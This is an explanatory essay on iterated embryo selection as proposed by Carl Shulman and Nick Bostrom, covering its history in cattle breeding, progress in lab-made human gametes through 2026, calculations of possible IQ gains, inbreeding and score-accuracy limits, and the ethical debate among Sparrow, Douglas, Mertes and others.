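# Iterated embryo selection as a path to superintelligence: the proposal of Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom

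## The proposal and the laboratory cycle it depends on

Iterated embryo selection (IES) is a proposed method of breeding humans through many generations in the laboratory before any child is born. Technicians would score a batch of embryos by their DNA and keep the best. They would grow new eggs and sperm from the cells of those embryos, cross these to make another batch, and repeat the process. Only an embryo from the last round would be placed in a womb. Carl Shulman described the method under this name in 2009, in the notes to *The Uncertain Future*, a scenario-planning tool from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later presented the idea in the form most people now know, in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014).

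Much of Shulman and Bostrom's paper concerns single-round embryo selection, in which a couple chooses once among its own embryos by genetic score. They expected this to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. With eggs and sperm made from stem cells, selection could be repeated many times on the same stock, and they put the possible gain at more than 100 IQ points. Bostrom included the idea in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014) as one of the biological routes to superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's guide to that chapter, genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

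In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means joining egg and sperm in a dish and transferring an embryo to the womb. Eggs and sperm are gametes, cells with one set of chromosomes where other body cells have two. A pluripotent stem cell can turn into any cell type of the body. Researchers get such cells from embryos about a week old. They can also make "induced" pluripotent stem cells by reprogramming ordinary body cells into an embryo-like state, according to the National Academies' *In Vitro–Derived Human Gametes as a Reproductive Technology* (2023). In vitro gametogenesis (IVG) means making gametes from stem cells. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The IQ scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

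### Cattle breeders got there first

Others proposed versions of the cycle before Shulman. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, traces the idea to cattle breeding in *History of Iterated Embryo Selection*. In 1989 Betteridge and colleagues proposed taking immature eggs from female fetuses, fertilising them with sperm from an elite bull, and repeating this with a new bull each generation. They could not tell good embryos from poor ones, so their line could improve only to the average of the bulls. Two years later Georges and Massey added selection by genetic markers and called the result "velogenetics", with a generation time of three to six months. Chris Haley and Peter Visscher proposed the full cycle in 1998. Breeders would select among cell cultures grown from fertilised eggs, induce the chosen cultures to form gametes in the dish, fertilise the resulting eggs, select again, and regenerate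 an animal only at the end. They named it "whizzogenetics", a facetious name that Branwen suspects helped people forget the proposal.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached the same idea through bioethics. His *In vitro eugenics* (2013) described the deliberate breeding of human beings through several generations of stem-cell lines, and cited neither Shulman nor the cattle literature. In a later reply to critics, *Reproductive technologies, risk, enhancement and the value of genetic relatedness*, he remarked that Shulman and Bostrom were writing about "the same technology" under another name. Livestock researchers published the idea again in 2018 as "in vitro breeding". These separate inventions suggest that the idea comes easily to anyone thinking about both genetic scoring and laboratory gametes, though the laboratory work itself is difficult.

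Shulman and Bostrom set out four steps: select embryos by genotype, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross these, and repeat. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reproduces these steps.

### Scoring and selecting embryos

The cycle starts with embryos from ordinary IVF. A clinic lets them grow for several days, takes a few cells from each, reads the DNA, and ranks the embryos by polygenic score. Parents can already buy this service. Quillette's *Embryo Selection* (2025) names LifeView, Herasight, Nucleus and Orchid Biosciences as sellers of embryo screening.

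The supply of embryos limits selection. A typical IVF cycle yields about five, according to *Superbabies*, an essay on genetic enhancement, and a group of five will rarely contain one with an extreme score. IES would ease this shortage after the first round, because eggs grown in a dish do not require hormone injections and surgery. Reading the DNA might also get easier. Sparrow notes that technicians could do it while the stem cells from each embryo are multiplying, which would give them a whole colony to sample instead of a few cells.

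A slightly inaccurate genetic score does little harm to a couple who use it once to choose an embryo. The same error could do more harm in IES, because technicians would use the score in every round of selection, and each later generation would descend from the embryos they had chosen with it.

### Turning embryos into eggs and sperm

The next step is to extract stem cells from the chosen embryos and "convert them to sperm and ova, maturing within 6 months or less". Laboratories have derived stem-cell lines from human embryos since 1998. The conversion is called in vitro gametogenesis (IVG), and by late 2026 nobody had used it to produce a mature human egg or sperm.

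Early in an embryo's development, a small group of cells, the primordial germ cells, separates from the rest. To produce working eggs or sperm, these cells must go through meiosis and an epigenetic reset. Meiosis is a form of cell division in which matching chromosomes pair up, swap stretches of DNA and separate, leaving each gamete with a single set. In the epigenetic reset, germ cells erase most of the inherited chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active. They then lay down new marks, in one pattern for eggs and another for sperm, and a normal embryo needs both patterns. The surrounding tissue of the ovary or testis guides these processes, so a laboratory has to supply a substitute for that tissue as well as the germ cells.

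Scientists have bred mice from eggs and sperm made from stem cells. EuroStemCell's *Reproduction and Fertility* credits two Japanese biologists, Katsuhiko Hayashi and Mitinori Saitou, with producing healthy, fertile pups from stem-cell-derived sperm in 2011 and from stem-cell-derived eggs the year after. In those experiments the germ cells matured partly inside living animals. Hikabe, Hayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Reconstitution in Vitro of the Entire Cycle of the Mouse Female Germ Line*, then made eggs in culture from pluripotent stem cells, including induced ones that began as skin cells. The pups lived normal lifespans and had healthy pups of their own. The team also derived new stem cells from embryos made with those eggs. This result matters a good deal for IES because it completed one round of the cycle on the female side. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Japanese scientists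 at a 2023 workshop described making both sperm and eggs from the tail cells of adult mice and getting apparently healthy pups from them.

Human cells have proved slower and harder to work with. Conception, a start-up that wants to sell IVG as a fertility treatment and counts Hayashi as a collaborator, announced the most advanced result for eggs in June 2026. *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes how the company turned blood cells into induced stem cells, and these into both primordial germ cells and the helper cells of an ovary. When mixed, the two kinds of cell formed "mini-ovaries", small balls of tissue that organised themselves much as a developing human ovary does. Inside them, germ cells entered meiosis, assembled the machinery that pairs chromosomes, and became primary oocytes enclosed in follicles. The culture used no natural human tissue. Conception makes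 thousands of these mini-ovaries, containing millions of future egg cells in total.

IES requires mature eggs, and a primary oocyte is immature. It has begun meiosis and paused, so it still holds both sets of chromosomes and must separate them to become a gamete. Conception said it had yet to grow the cells to maturity, and it reported no fertilisation, embryo or birth.

Another group used a different method to make fertilisable human eggs from skin cells. *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (Vazquez, 2026) describes this preliminary work, which used the cloning technique behind Dolly the sheep. The technique puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. It could matter a great deal to women without working eggs, but it suits IES poorly because each new egg uses up a donated one, and the supply of donated eggs is the limit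 that IVG is supposed to remove.

Work on growing sperm is less advanced. On 10 July 2026, Eoin Whelan, Kotaro Sasaki and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a study in *Cell Stem Cell* (described in Wen 2026, *实验室培养精子*, "Growing sperm in the laboratory"). They turned human blood cells into induced stem cells and then into early germ cells, mixed these with supporting cells from the developing testes of mice, and grafted the mixture onto the kidneys of living mice. The grafts formed tubules like those of a testis. After six months the human cells had become spermatogonia, the cells that give rise to sperm, with gene activity close to that of natural ones. Most developed no further. Some began meiosis, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*, but none became sperm, and macaque cells stalled in the same way. Sasaki suspects a mismatch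 between the human germ cells and the mouse supporting cells. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at UCLA commenting on the study, thinks the next step is to try human supporting cells.

On 23 November, *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis* (Delange, 2026) discussed claims that human sperm have already been made in a dish, along with the scientific and safety problems that remain. In vitro spermatogenesis, though, usually means something narrower than IVG. Immature germ cells are taken from a man's testis and complete their development in culture. This could help an infertile man, but it does not by itself help anyone run IES, since a week-old embryo has no testis and no germ cells to take. The two methods might one day be combined, with stem cells supplying the spermatogonia and the fertility method turning them into sperm. But nobody yet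 knows whether the Pennsylvania spermatogonia function. Sasaki wants to test this in macaques because the same test in humans would raise ethical problems.

### Crossing the new gametes

If mature human eggs and sperm could be made this way, combining them would be the easy part, because embryologists already fertilise eggs in dishes every day. Fertilising eggs from one selected embryo with sperm from another would produce a new batch of embryos, perhaps hundreds, compared with about five in a typical IVF cycle. Sparrow adds that breeders could freeze gametes or embryos and cross them with those of any earlier generation, which is harder for breeders who rely on adult animals. In humans, this step can't happen until the previous one, making mature gametes, succeeds. The most likely failure would also begin in that earlier step, because an egg or sperm that went through meiosis badly has the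 wrong number of chromosomes, and the resulting embryo dies or develops abnormally.

The large predicted gains depend on deriving both eggs and sperm from selected embryos. Lab-made eggs are closer to being possible than lab-made sperm, but using eggs alone would limit the gains. Breeders could derive eggs from the best female embryo, fertilise them with sperm from ordinary men, pick the best female embryo again, and repeat. Suppose each round of selection raises the result by an amount *g* above the average of the two parents. Because the ordinary father contributes nothing extra, each round halves what the line has gained and then adds *g*. The total gain goes from *g* to 1.5*g* to 1.75*g* and stays below 2*g*. Betteridge's cattle scheme had a ceiling for much the same reason. When both parents come from the selected stock, each round adds the full *g* for as long as useful variation lasts.

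Eggs and sperm must both come from the same breeding stock. Sparrow expects that cells from women will not yield sperm, because the Y chromosome has a role in making sperm, but that cells from men may well yield eggs. A breeding programme would therefore need good male embryos in every round.

### Repeating the cycle

To estimate how long one cycle takes, Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for the gametes to mature, while Sparrow went through the stages one by one.

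| Stage | Sparrow's estimate |
|---|---|
| Sperm from stem cells | 35 to 70 days |
| Eggs from stem cells | about six months in the body, perhaps less in a dish |
| Fertilisation and growth to a week-old embryo | 7 days |
| New stem cells from that embryo | at least 28 days, or several months for a well-characterised line |

He settled on four to six months a generation, which makes two or three generations a year and twenty to thirty in a decade. By his own figures, a generation takes about seven months if eggs mature at the pace they do in the body, so his estimate assumes they can mature faster. His figure of seventy days for sperm is also too optimistic, because that is the time from spermatogonium to sperm in an adult testis. The Pennsylvania cells needed six months in the graft just to become spermatogonia. In Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries*, a researcher describes feeding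 ovarian organoids every other day for the several months they take to form follicles, after which the egg must still grow. Faster protocols may well arrive, but at the speeds on record in 2026, a generation would take closer to a year than to six months.

The accumulation of small defects is a bigger worry than speed. A fertility clinic needs only one good egg or sperm, once, and can combine it with a natural sperm or egg. IES needs both eggs and sperm from the same lines in every round, and each round starts from the products of the last, so defects too small for a clinic to notice could accumulate. If 90 per cent of lines came through each round sound, and nobody could tell which ones, only about 35 per cent would still be sound after ten rounds. If 99 per cent came through each round sound, about 90 per cent would still be sound after ten.

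In 2013 Sparrow called this the practical barrier to the whole idea. Epigenetic changes too slight to spoil a single generation might build up until the cells could no longer form gametes, or until using the embryos would be irresponsible. He also gave two reasons for hope. Germ cells reset most epigenetic marks, so each generation might correct the errors of the one before. And any laboratory able to certify a gamete for a fertility patient could apply the same test in every round of IES. Both points are fair, but the first assumes that the reset works properly, and the reset is part of the process the laboratory has to imitate. The second would make the errors detectable at the expense of extra testing, provided that the test catches everything that matters.

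No reset removes mutations, however. Stem cells spend weeks or months dividing in culture, and those that divide faster leave more descendants. In a 2011 study that *Do pluripotent stem cells offer a new path to reproduction* cites, Laurent and colleagues found that human stem cells gain and lose copies of genes during reprogramming and over time in culture, including genes that govern cell proliferation. Technicians who sequence every line can discard the damaged ones, but part of their selection would then go toward removing damage.

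Even one round of ordinary IVF may have lasting effects. Bartolomei (2026), in *Mouse offspring conceived by in vitro fertilization exhibit accelerated reproductive aging*, reports that mice conceived this way suffer premature ovarian insufficiency, or early failure of the ovaries. The result does not show that children conceived by IVF have the same problem, but it does show that harm can stay hidden until well into adult life, where no test on an embryo would find it. The healthy, fertile pups of 2016 are the best evidence against lasting harm, but they came from only one round in the laboratory and then reproduced naturally.

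### Epigenetics or prediction as the bottleneck

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who advocates human germline engineering, argued in *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025) that "epigenomic correctness" is a tighter bottleneck than predicting intelligence from DNA, which discussions of genetic enhancement often focus on. Epigenomic correctness means getting a cell that has the chosen genome into the epigenetic state from which a healthy baby can grow. In his view, existing genetic scores would already support large changes if someone could apply them strongly, but no one can do that and end with a cell fit to start a pregnancy. A faulty epigenetic state can end the pregnancy or produce a living child with a disorder.

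He therefore wants more sequencing of epigenetic states in human reproduction, for instance to learn how much single cells within one early embryo naturally differ, since nobody can certify a state as normal without knowing the normal range. He also wants more people and money for culturing ovarian follicles, which he considers a likely way forward for making eggs. Finally, he points to methods that might largely avoid the problem. One is chromosome selection, which means choosing the best individual chromosomes from several cells or donors and transplanting them intact. If the chromosomes keep their existing marks, the laboratory does not need to recreate them, whereas IES has to create the correct state afresh in every round.

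The record up to late 2026 supports his ordering. Companies sell polygenic scores to parents, but no laboratory has produced a mature human gamete from stem cells. Even if the epigenetic problem were solved, prediction might not be good enough for what Shulman and Bostrom proposed, because a score that is useful for choosing among five siblings may be inaccurate after ten rounds of breeding.

Companies will probably develop only part of what IES requires. In the Center for Genetics and Society's *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes*, Jennifer Denbow, a severe critic of Bostrom, found no indication that Conception or its rivals Gameto and Ivy Natal planned to pursue IES. Their customers would be people who want a child of their own, and one healthy gamete is enough for that. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033, from the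 forecasting site Metaculus, for the first live birth from stem-cell-derived gametes. The entry doesn't say when the forecast was made, so it may not reflect the 2026 results. A child from one laboratory-made egg and ordinary sperm would presumably count as such a birth, though it would complete only half of one round of IES.

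## How many IQ points repeated selection could add

A standard calculation in animal breeding gives the expected gain from choosing among one batch of embryos. Adding up that gain over many rounds produces the figure of 100 or more IQ points for IES.

### One batch

Brothers and sisters differ genetically because each parent passes on a random half of its DNA. Where the effects of genetic variants simply add up, this shuffling produces half of the genetic variance in a population (variance is the square of the standard deviation). The other half lies between couples, and a couple choosing among its own embryos can't use it. Suppose a polygenic score captures a share *v* of the variance in IQ, counting only what a child's own DNA causes. The predicted IQs of one couple's embryos then have a standard deviation of 15 × √(*v*/2), and picking the best of *n* embryos instead of a random one gives

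expected gain = *i*(*n*) × 15 × √(*v*/2)

Here *i*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples whose embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, the value the formula gives for *v* = 0.5. *Choose the best of your virtual children* calls this conservative, because real siblings have a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points. However, some of that spread comes from siblings' different experiences, which embryo selection cannot affect.

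| Embryos in the batch | *i*(*n*) | Expected gain in IQ points, *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Choosing the best of 10 embryos instead of the best of 2 adds about 7 IQ points. Choosing from 1,000 instead of 100 adds between 5 and 6, but requires 900 more embryos. An extra embryo helps only if it scores higher than all the others. In a batch of 100, the next one has about a 1 per cent chance of doing that, and the margin will usually be very small because the bell curve falls off so fast at the top.

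In practice, selection at a fertility clinic adds fewer points than the table suggests. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos with the genetic scores of 2016 would add about 3 points. When he modelled two real groups of IVF patients, allowing for embryos that do not survive freezing or fail to implant, the gain fell to between 0.4 and 0.7 points. Such losses would matter less in IES, where embryos would be plentiful.

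### Ten batches in a row

Adding rounds of selection raises IQ much more than adding embryos to a single round. If technicians cross two embryos that each ranked first in a batch of ten, the next batch averages 11.5 points higher, and reshuffled DNA makes its embryos vary around that new average. Each round therefore starts from a higher average, while enlarging a single batch only improves the odds of finding a rare extreme in the original range. At 11.5 points per round, five rounds add 58 points and ten add 115. Ten rounds use about 200 embryos, with two batches of ten per round, one for each parent. Selecting the best embryo from a single batch of 200 would add about 21 points.

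This sum assumes that the spread among embryos never shrinks. If it shrank by a tenth each round, a rate chosen only for illustration, five rounds would add about 47 points and ten about 75, and the total would never reach 115 however many rounds followed. Shulman and Bostrom said only that five rounds of one-in-ten selection would add less than 65 points and ten less than 130, because of diminishing returns. Both limits work out at 13 points a round, which is close to the average advantage of the top tenth of a very large pool and may have been calculated that way.

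A simplified model shows how crossing ordinary people's embryos could produce someone beyond the whole existing range of IQ. Suppose 10,000 variants affect IQ equally, and the favourable and unfavourable versions of each are equally common. Everyone has two copies of each variant, so a genome resembles 20,000 coin tosses. The average person has 10,000 favourable copies, with a standard deviation of about 71. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, a genome that raised IQ 115 points above the average would contain roughly 10,770 favourable copies, or 54 per cent of the 20,000. Real variants differ in effect and frequency, but the same logic applies to any trait shaped by thousands of small effects. Nobody alive has close to the full set of favourable versions, and ten rounds of selection would still fall far short of it.

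### How well scores predict IQ

The value *v* = 0.5 assumes a far better score than anyone has in 2026. Karavani and colleagues (2019) applied breeding theory to embryo selection and estimated that the top-scoring embryo would be only about 2.5 IQ points above the average of its batch. They concluded that selection had limited utility. Scores have improved since then, but researchers disagree about how much.

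A score that predicts well among unrelated people may predict less well among one couple's embryos. Parents who carry variants associated with schooling may also give their children more books, more money and a better neighbourhood, so the score partly predicts upbringing, which would be the same for all the embryos. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* reports that scores predict up to 11 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability among unrelated people. According to a summary of its results, about half of that predictive power came from differences between families, which might leave a *v* of only 5 or 6 per cent.

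Other data are more favorable to the scores. *Random Genetic Variation Links Personality to Earnings and Wealth* (2026) compares people's own genetic scores with those of their parents. When the parents' scores are held fixed, the remaining differences in people's own scores come from chance in inheritance, which is the variation embryo selection uses. In predicting cognitive test results, a person's own cognitive score had a coefficient of 0.105, while the parents' scores had a coefficient of 0.014, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The parents' scores mattered more for years of education, with about a third of the weight of the person's own. So the family background problem looks much worse for schooling than for test performance, at least in this sample.

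The geneticist Alexander Gusev argued against the companies in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. A large sibling study by Howe and colleagues (2022) had estimated that the usual kind of genetic data can explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families. Gusev treats this as an upper limit for any score built from such data, however large the sample. He simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of 6 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, which matches the formula above for *v* = 0.14. The score available when he wrote captured 4.9 per cent of the variance, which gives a gain of 3.6 points. He notes that one person's results on two IQ tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. That is a useful warning to a couple deciding what to pay for, but it has less force against IES, because ten gains of 6 points would add up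 to far more than the noise in any test.

The screening companies now advertise more than Gusev's limit seems to allow. In September 2026 Nucleus presented a model with about 7 million variants that, by its own evaluation on some 40,000 siblings, explained about 19 per cent of cognitive variation within families. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that the 14.3 points the company advertises is the gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7.2 points, which also agrees with the formula. *How to Make Superbabies* gives a gain of 3 to 7 points for Heliospect, an earlier company. All these figures are calculated, and nobody has tested the children of such a programme as adults. In September the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, found that Nucleus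 had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

Defenders of the scores reasonably argue that measurement error could explain how a score accounts for 19 per cent of the variance when the limit is 14 per cent. Large genetic studies often rely on tests lasting a few minutes, and genes cannot predict lucky guesses. If 60 per cent of the variance in a short test reflects stable ability, a limit of 14 per cent for the test results becomes 23 per cent for the ability itself. Branwen's pooled estimates for unrelated people also rise, from 33 per cent with existing tests to 44 per cent with better ones. The correction is sound in principle, but its size depends on how reliable one assumes the test to be, and a company selling a score has an incentive to assume low reliability because that raises the corrected figure.

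The dispute matters less for IES than the difference in *v* suggests, because the gain is proportional to the square root of *v*. A score with 28 per cent of the power that Shulman and Bostrom assumed still gives 53 per cent of the gain. The table below assumes selection of the best of ten embryos in each round. The lower number in each cell applies the illustrative shrinkage of a tenth per round.

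| Share of IQ variance captured (*v*) | One round | Five rounds | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6 | 15 to 18 | 24 to 36 |
| 0.14 | 6.1 | 25 to 31 | 40 to 61 |
| 0.19 | 7.1 | 29 to 36 | 46 to 71 |
| 0.50 | 11.5 | 47 to 58 | 75 to 115 |

Benson-Tilsen's claim that existing scores could already support large changes is therefore reasonable. But the "more than 100 points" in the original proposal requires a score close to the one in the bottom row, and no published score is near that.

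Gusev also worries about a finding by Young and colleagues (2022), who separated the effects of people's own variants on IQ from the effects associated with the same variants in their parents. The two had a correlation of −0.59. Taken literally, variants that raise a child's score when the child carries them would tend to lower it when the parents carry them. Gusev doesn't think genes work this way. He suspects some unknown distortion in the data, and a simulation of biased sampling reproduced only part of the effect. IES would carry any such error through every round.

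### Inbreeding and the number of founders

The simplest version of IES would start with one couple and cross the best brother with the best sister in every later round, but the inbreeding would be disastrous. Almost everyone carries some harmful recessive variants, which do little damage unless a person has two copies, and relatives tend to carry the same ones. The child of a brother and sister has, on average, two copies of the same ancestral DNA across a quarter of the genome. After ten rounds, the first between an unrelated couple and the rest between siblings, the figure would be about 86 per cent. An ordinary polygenic score would reflect little of this harm, because it counts each copy of a variant as a small, separate addition.

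Inbreeding also reduces the variation that selection needs, because an embryo with two identical copies of a stretch of DNA passes the same version to all its gametes. Under continued brother-sister crossing, the spread within batches eventually falls by about a tenth each round, so the illustrative rate used above corresponds to a programme about as inbred as possible.

Using more parents would largely solve this problem. In standard breeding theory, a population with *N* parents loses about 1/(2*N*) of its genetic variance per generation by chance. With 50 parents a round, the loss is 1 per cent, and ten rounds at *v* = 0.5 would give about 113 of the full 115 points. But if each parent is the best of a batch of ten, the laboratory has to make and sequence 500 embryos every round and keep all 50 lines healthy. In the passage that *Choose the best of your virtual children* reproduces, Shulman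 and Bostrom say IES would need either many donors or a good deal of selection against harmful recessives, which leaves less selection for intelligence.

Even with many founders, fast selection loses useful variants. DNA passes down in long blocks, so a favourable variant that sits beside several unfavourable ones tends to disappear with them. Once no embryo in the stock carries it, later rounds cannot bring it back. Branwen describes this as a speed limit, because breeders have to trade a larger gain now against variants they may want later. A couple who wanted a child related to one of them would also lose some of the gain, because a child from that parent's gamete and one from the finished line would inherit only about half of the line's advantage.

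### Whether the score would stay accurate

Most of the variants in a polygenic score are markers that have no effect themselves but that people usually inherit along with a nearby causal variant. Whenever chromosomes swap stretches during meiosis, some markers separate from their causal variants, and the score predicts a little less accurately. Branwen considers this unimportant for ordinary embryo selection, since researchers will have published better scores long before it matters. That reasoning does not carry over to IES, which would pack ten generations into a few years. None of the embryos along the way would grow up to take a test, so researchers could not recalibrate the score on the line they were breeding.

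The separation of markers from the variants that cause the effect would probably reduce the score's accuracy only modestly over ten rounds. A marker a million DNA letters from the causal variant separates from it in roughly 1 per cent of meioses, so about 90 per cent of the association would remain after ten generations. A model with 7 million variants has one every few hundred letters on average, so its markers can be much closer than that. The bigger problem is that selection works fastest on the variants whose effects researchers know best. As those become universal in the stock, the remaining differences are those the score predicts badly.

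Ancestry also complicates the choice of founders. Donors from many parts of the world would supply more genetic variation, but Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* notes that most of the research has used people of Western European ancestry, with little guarantee that the predictions work for others. A marker correlated with a causal variant in one population may not be correlated with it elsewhere. The programme with the most predictable results would therefore use many unrelated donors from one well-studied population, but it would miss any useful variants found only in other populations.

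### What an IQ of 200 would mean

An IQ score ranks a person by how far they are from the average of a reference sample. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200 or higher, and 76 billion is more than nine times the number of people alive. Ten full rounds of selection would bring an average starting population to an IQ of 215, a level that fewer than one person in 100 trillion would otherwise reach. No reference sample could be large enough to calibrate such scores, and tests are already unreliable at distinguishing between people well below that level.

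A prediction of 215 therefore means that the estimated effects of an embryo's genetic variants add up to 115 points above the average. Nobody knows what such a person could do, or whether the step from 185 to 215 would matter as much as the step from 100 to 130. One participant in the *SRG 4* discussion doubted that even a person three standard deviations above the mathematician John von Neumann could be an expert in every field, because they would run out of time and memory. Such a person might still be better than anyone else at whatever they chose to study.

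The effects of genes may also not keep adding up. Another participant objected that what one gene does depends on which versions of other genes are present, so a list of separate effects would mislead. The reply was that additive effects account for most of the heritability, and that methods which ignore interactions work well. For height, enlarging the sample from 130,000 to 250,000 people raised the share of variance that such methods explained from 13 to 29 per cent. This is a good answer for people like those in the studies, but a weaker one for IES. Nearly all of those people are within three or four standard deviations of the average, and a relationship that flattened out beyond that point would still look straight in their data. At 11.5 points a round, the first three or four rounds would stay roughly inside that range and the other six would go beyond it.

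Plant and animal breeding provides the best evidence that selection can go further. Agronomists at the University of Illinois have selected maize for oil content since 1896, and raised it from about 5 per cent of the kernel to around 20, far outside the range of the original plants. Modern broiler chickens grow to several times the weight of 1950s birds of the same age. These are strong precedents for large additive gains over many generations. But breeders raised each generation, measured it, and discarded the plants and birds that did badly, whereas IES would not allow that check until the final generation. Selection can also do harm, as fast growth brought lameness and heart failure in the chickens.

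Branwen accepts that intense breeding programmes sometimes backfire in this way, but he thinks this is unlikely for human intelligence, because variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with less disease and other good outcomes. Judging by the chickens, I would expect that to hold for modest gains, but IES would be an intense breeding programme.

 That evidence comes from people within the normal range, and it can't rule out costs that appear only far beyond it.

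His remedy is to select on several traits at once, as most breeders do. This protects against harm and raises the total benefit, but it reduces the gain in IQ. If a programme gives equal weight to *k* unrelated traits, each improves by only 1/√*k* of what it would gain alone. With two traits, the best of ten embryos adds about 8 IQ points a round instead of 11.5. Giving three other traits the same weight as intelligence would reduce the gain over ten rounds from 115 points to about 58, before any shrinkage. The loss would be smaller if the traits tend to improve together.

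## The ethics of the procedure and of its wide adoption

Many objections to IES apply equally to a couple choosing among five embryos at a clinic, but three apply particularly to IES: how it uses embryos, whose child it produces, and the risks to the first children it produces. Ten rounds of one-in-ten selection would use about 200 embryos if two were selected as parents in each round, and about 5,000 if fifty were. Technicians would discard nine in ten embryos and take apart nearly all the rest for stem cells.

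### Embryos as breeding stock

Some countries that allow IVF forbid scientists to create embryos for research, so laboratories there rely on embryos left over from fertility treatment. Sparrow attributes the difference to the value people place on having children and to a fear that embryos made for other purposes would become a commodity. IES falls between reproduction and research, because its aim may be a child but hardly any of the embryos it creates could become one.

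Sparrow expects bans on creating embryos for research to give way because of demand for infertility treatment, rather than enhancement. Before a clinic could offer laboratory-made gametes to an infertile couple, someone would have to fertilise some of them and check the embryos for abnormalities. In *Reproductive technologies, risk, enhancement, and the value of genetic relatedness*, Sparrow (2014) accepted that helping infertile couples would not sway people who object on principle. He predicted that popular demand would outweigh their objections politically, though perhaps not in every country. The National Catholic Register's *Orphaned at Conception* responded to his scenario by demanding protection for the unborn in fertility clinics as well as abortion facilities.

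*Stem cell-derived gametes, iterated in vitro reproduction, and genetic parenthood* (Douglas, 2014) summarises Helen Watt's objection that the process would force each intervening generation of embryos into genetic parenthood. This seems unlikely to persuade anyone, because people who think a week-old embryo can be wronged already have a more serious objection, which is that deriving stem cells normally destroys the embryo.

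### A child without genetic parents

A child of IES would get half its DNA from each of two embryos that never left the laboratory. Sparrow (2010), in *Orphaned at conception*, argued that such a child has no genetic parents, because a parent has to be a person, living or dead. In his view, an embryo has no life story in which the child could find a place, and no court can make it responsible for the child's care. The couples who supplied the first embryos would be genetic grandparents after one round, and each later round would make them more distant ancestors. If fifty unrelated founders contributed equally to a line, each would supply on average 2 per cent of the final child's DNA.

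Sparrow did not conclude that the child would have a bad life. Studies of adoption, IVF and donor conception suggest that children do well if the people who raise them love them, and a child with no genetic parents could not feel abandoned by them. He worried more that if the commissioning parents died or lost interest, nobody else would have any particular tie to the child. He proposed making those parents legally responsible for the child and perhaps requiring them to name a reserve couple. In *A moratorium on breeding better babies*, the bioethicist Heidi Mertes thinks he underestimates the problem, because people use most reproductive technologies to have a genetic link to their child.

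Douglas questions whether the child would be a genetic orphan. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Iterated in vitro reproduction and genetic orphans* gives his example. Jack and Jill supply sperm and eggs, a clinic runs many rounds of selection on their embryos with small additions of other people's DNA, and Jill gives birth to Jarvis, who has nearly half his DNA from each of them. Douglas proposes that a genetic parent is someone whose DNA reaches the child without passing through another human being. Some philosophers hold that an early embryo is a colony of cells and not yet a human being. If so, Jack's DNA reaches Jarvis without passing through another human being, and Jack is his genetic parent. The same view explains why the parents of identical twins are not their grandparents, even though the twins come from an embryo that split.

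Mertes replied that the definition gives odd results in other cases. For example, if an infertile couple cloned their existing child, that child would become the clone's parent. Douglas accepted some oddity and agreed that the definition probably doesn't settle any moral questions. A more practical problem is that Jarvis descends almost entirely from one couple, and ten rounds of crossing within one couple's embryos would produce the extreme inbreeding described earlier. The version of IES that best preserves kinship is therefore the least likely to produce a healthy child.

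A safer way to restore kinship is to breed the line from many founders and cross it with the parents at the end. If Jill's egg is fertilized with sperm from the finished line, she is a genetic parent in the ordinary sense, but the child gets only about half of the line's advantage. A line 115 points above average would give the child about 58 points, plus any gain from a last round of selection. If Jack also wants to be related to the child, the clinic could cross each of them with the line and then cross the two resulting embryos. The child would again have half of the line's advantage, and would be about as closely related to each of them as a grandchild.

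### Risk to the first children

The first births would be an experiment on the children, however thoroughly a laboratory tested its embryos. Sparrow points out that the same was true of IVF, and that nobody will know IVF is safe until people conceived by it have lived out their lives. He also appeals to an argument, associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, that a child born through IES would not otherwise have existed, so the procedure has not left it worse off as long as its life is worth living.

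Siegel, in *Some doubts about in vitro eugenics as a human enhancement technology* (2014), answered that even if the risks resemble those of early IVF, they are not necessarily as acceptable. Mertes went further and called for a moratorium. In his 2014 reply, Sparrow said that people often raise the issue of risk for other reasons. He argued that opponents of a technology do so because everyone cares about children, and researchers do so to postpone regulation until the animal results look good. He added that if IES gave children much better lives, that would be a better reason to try it than a couple's wish for a genetically related child.

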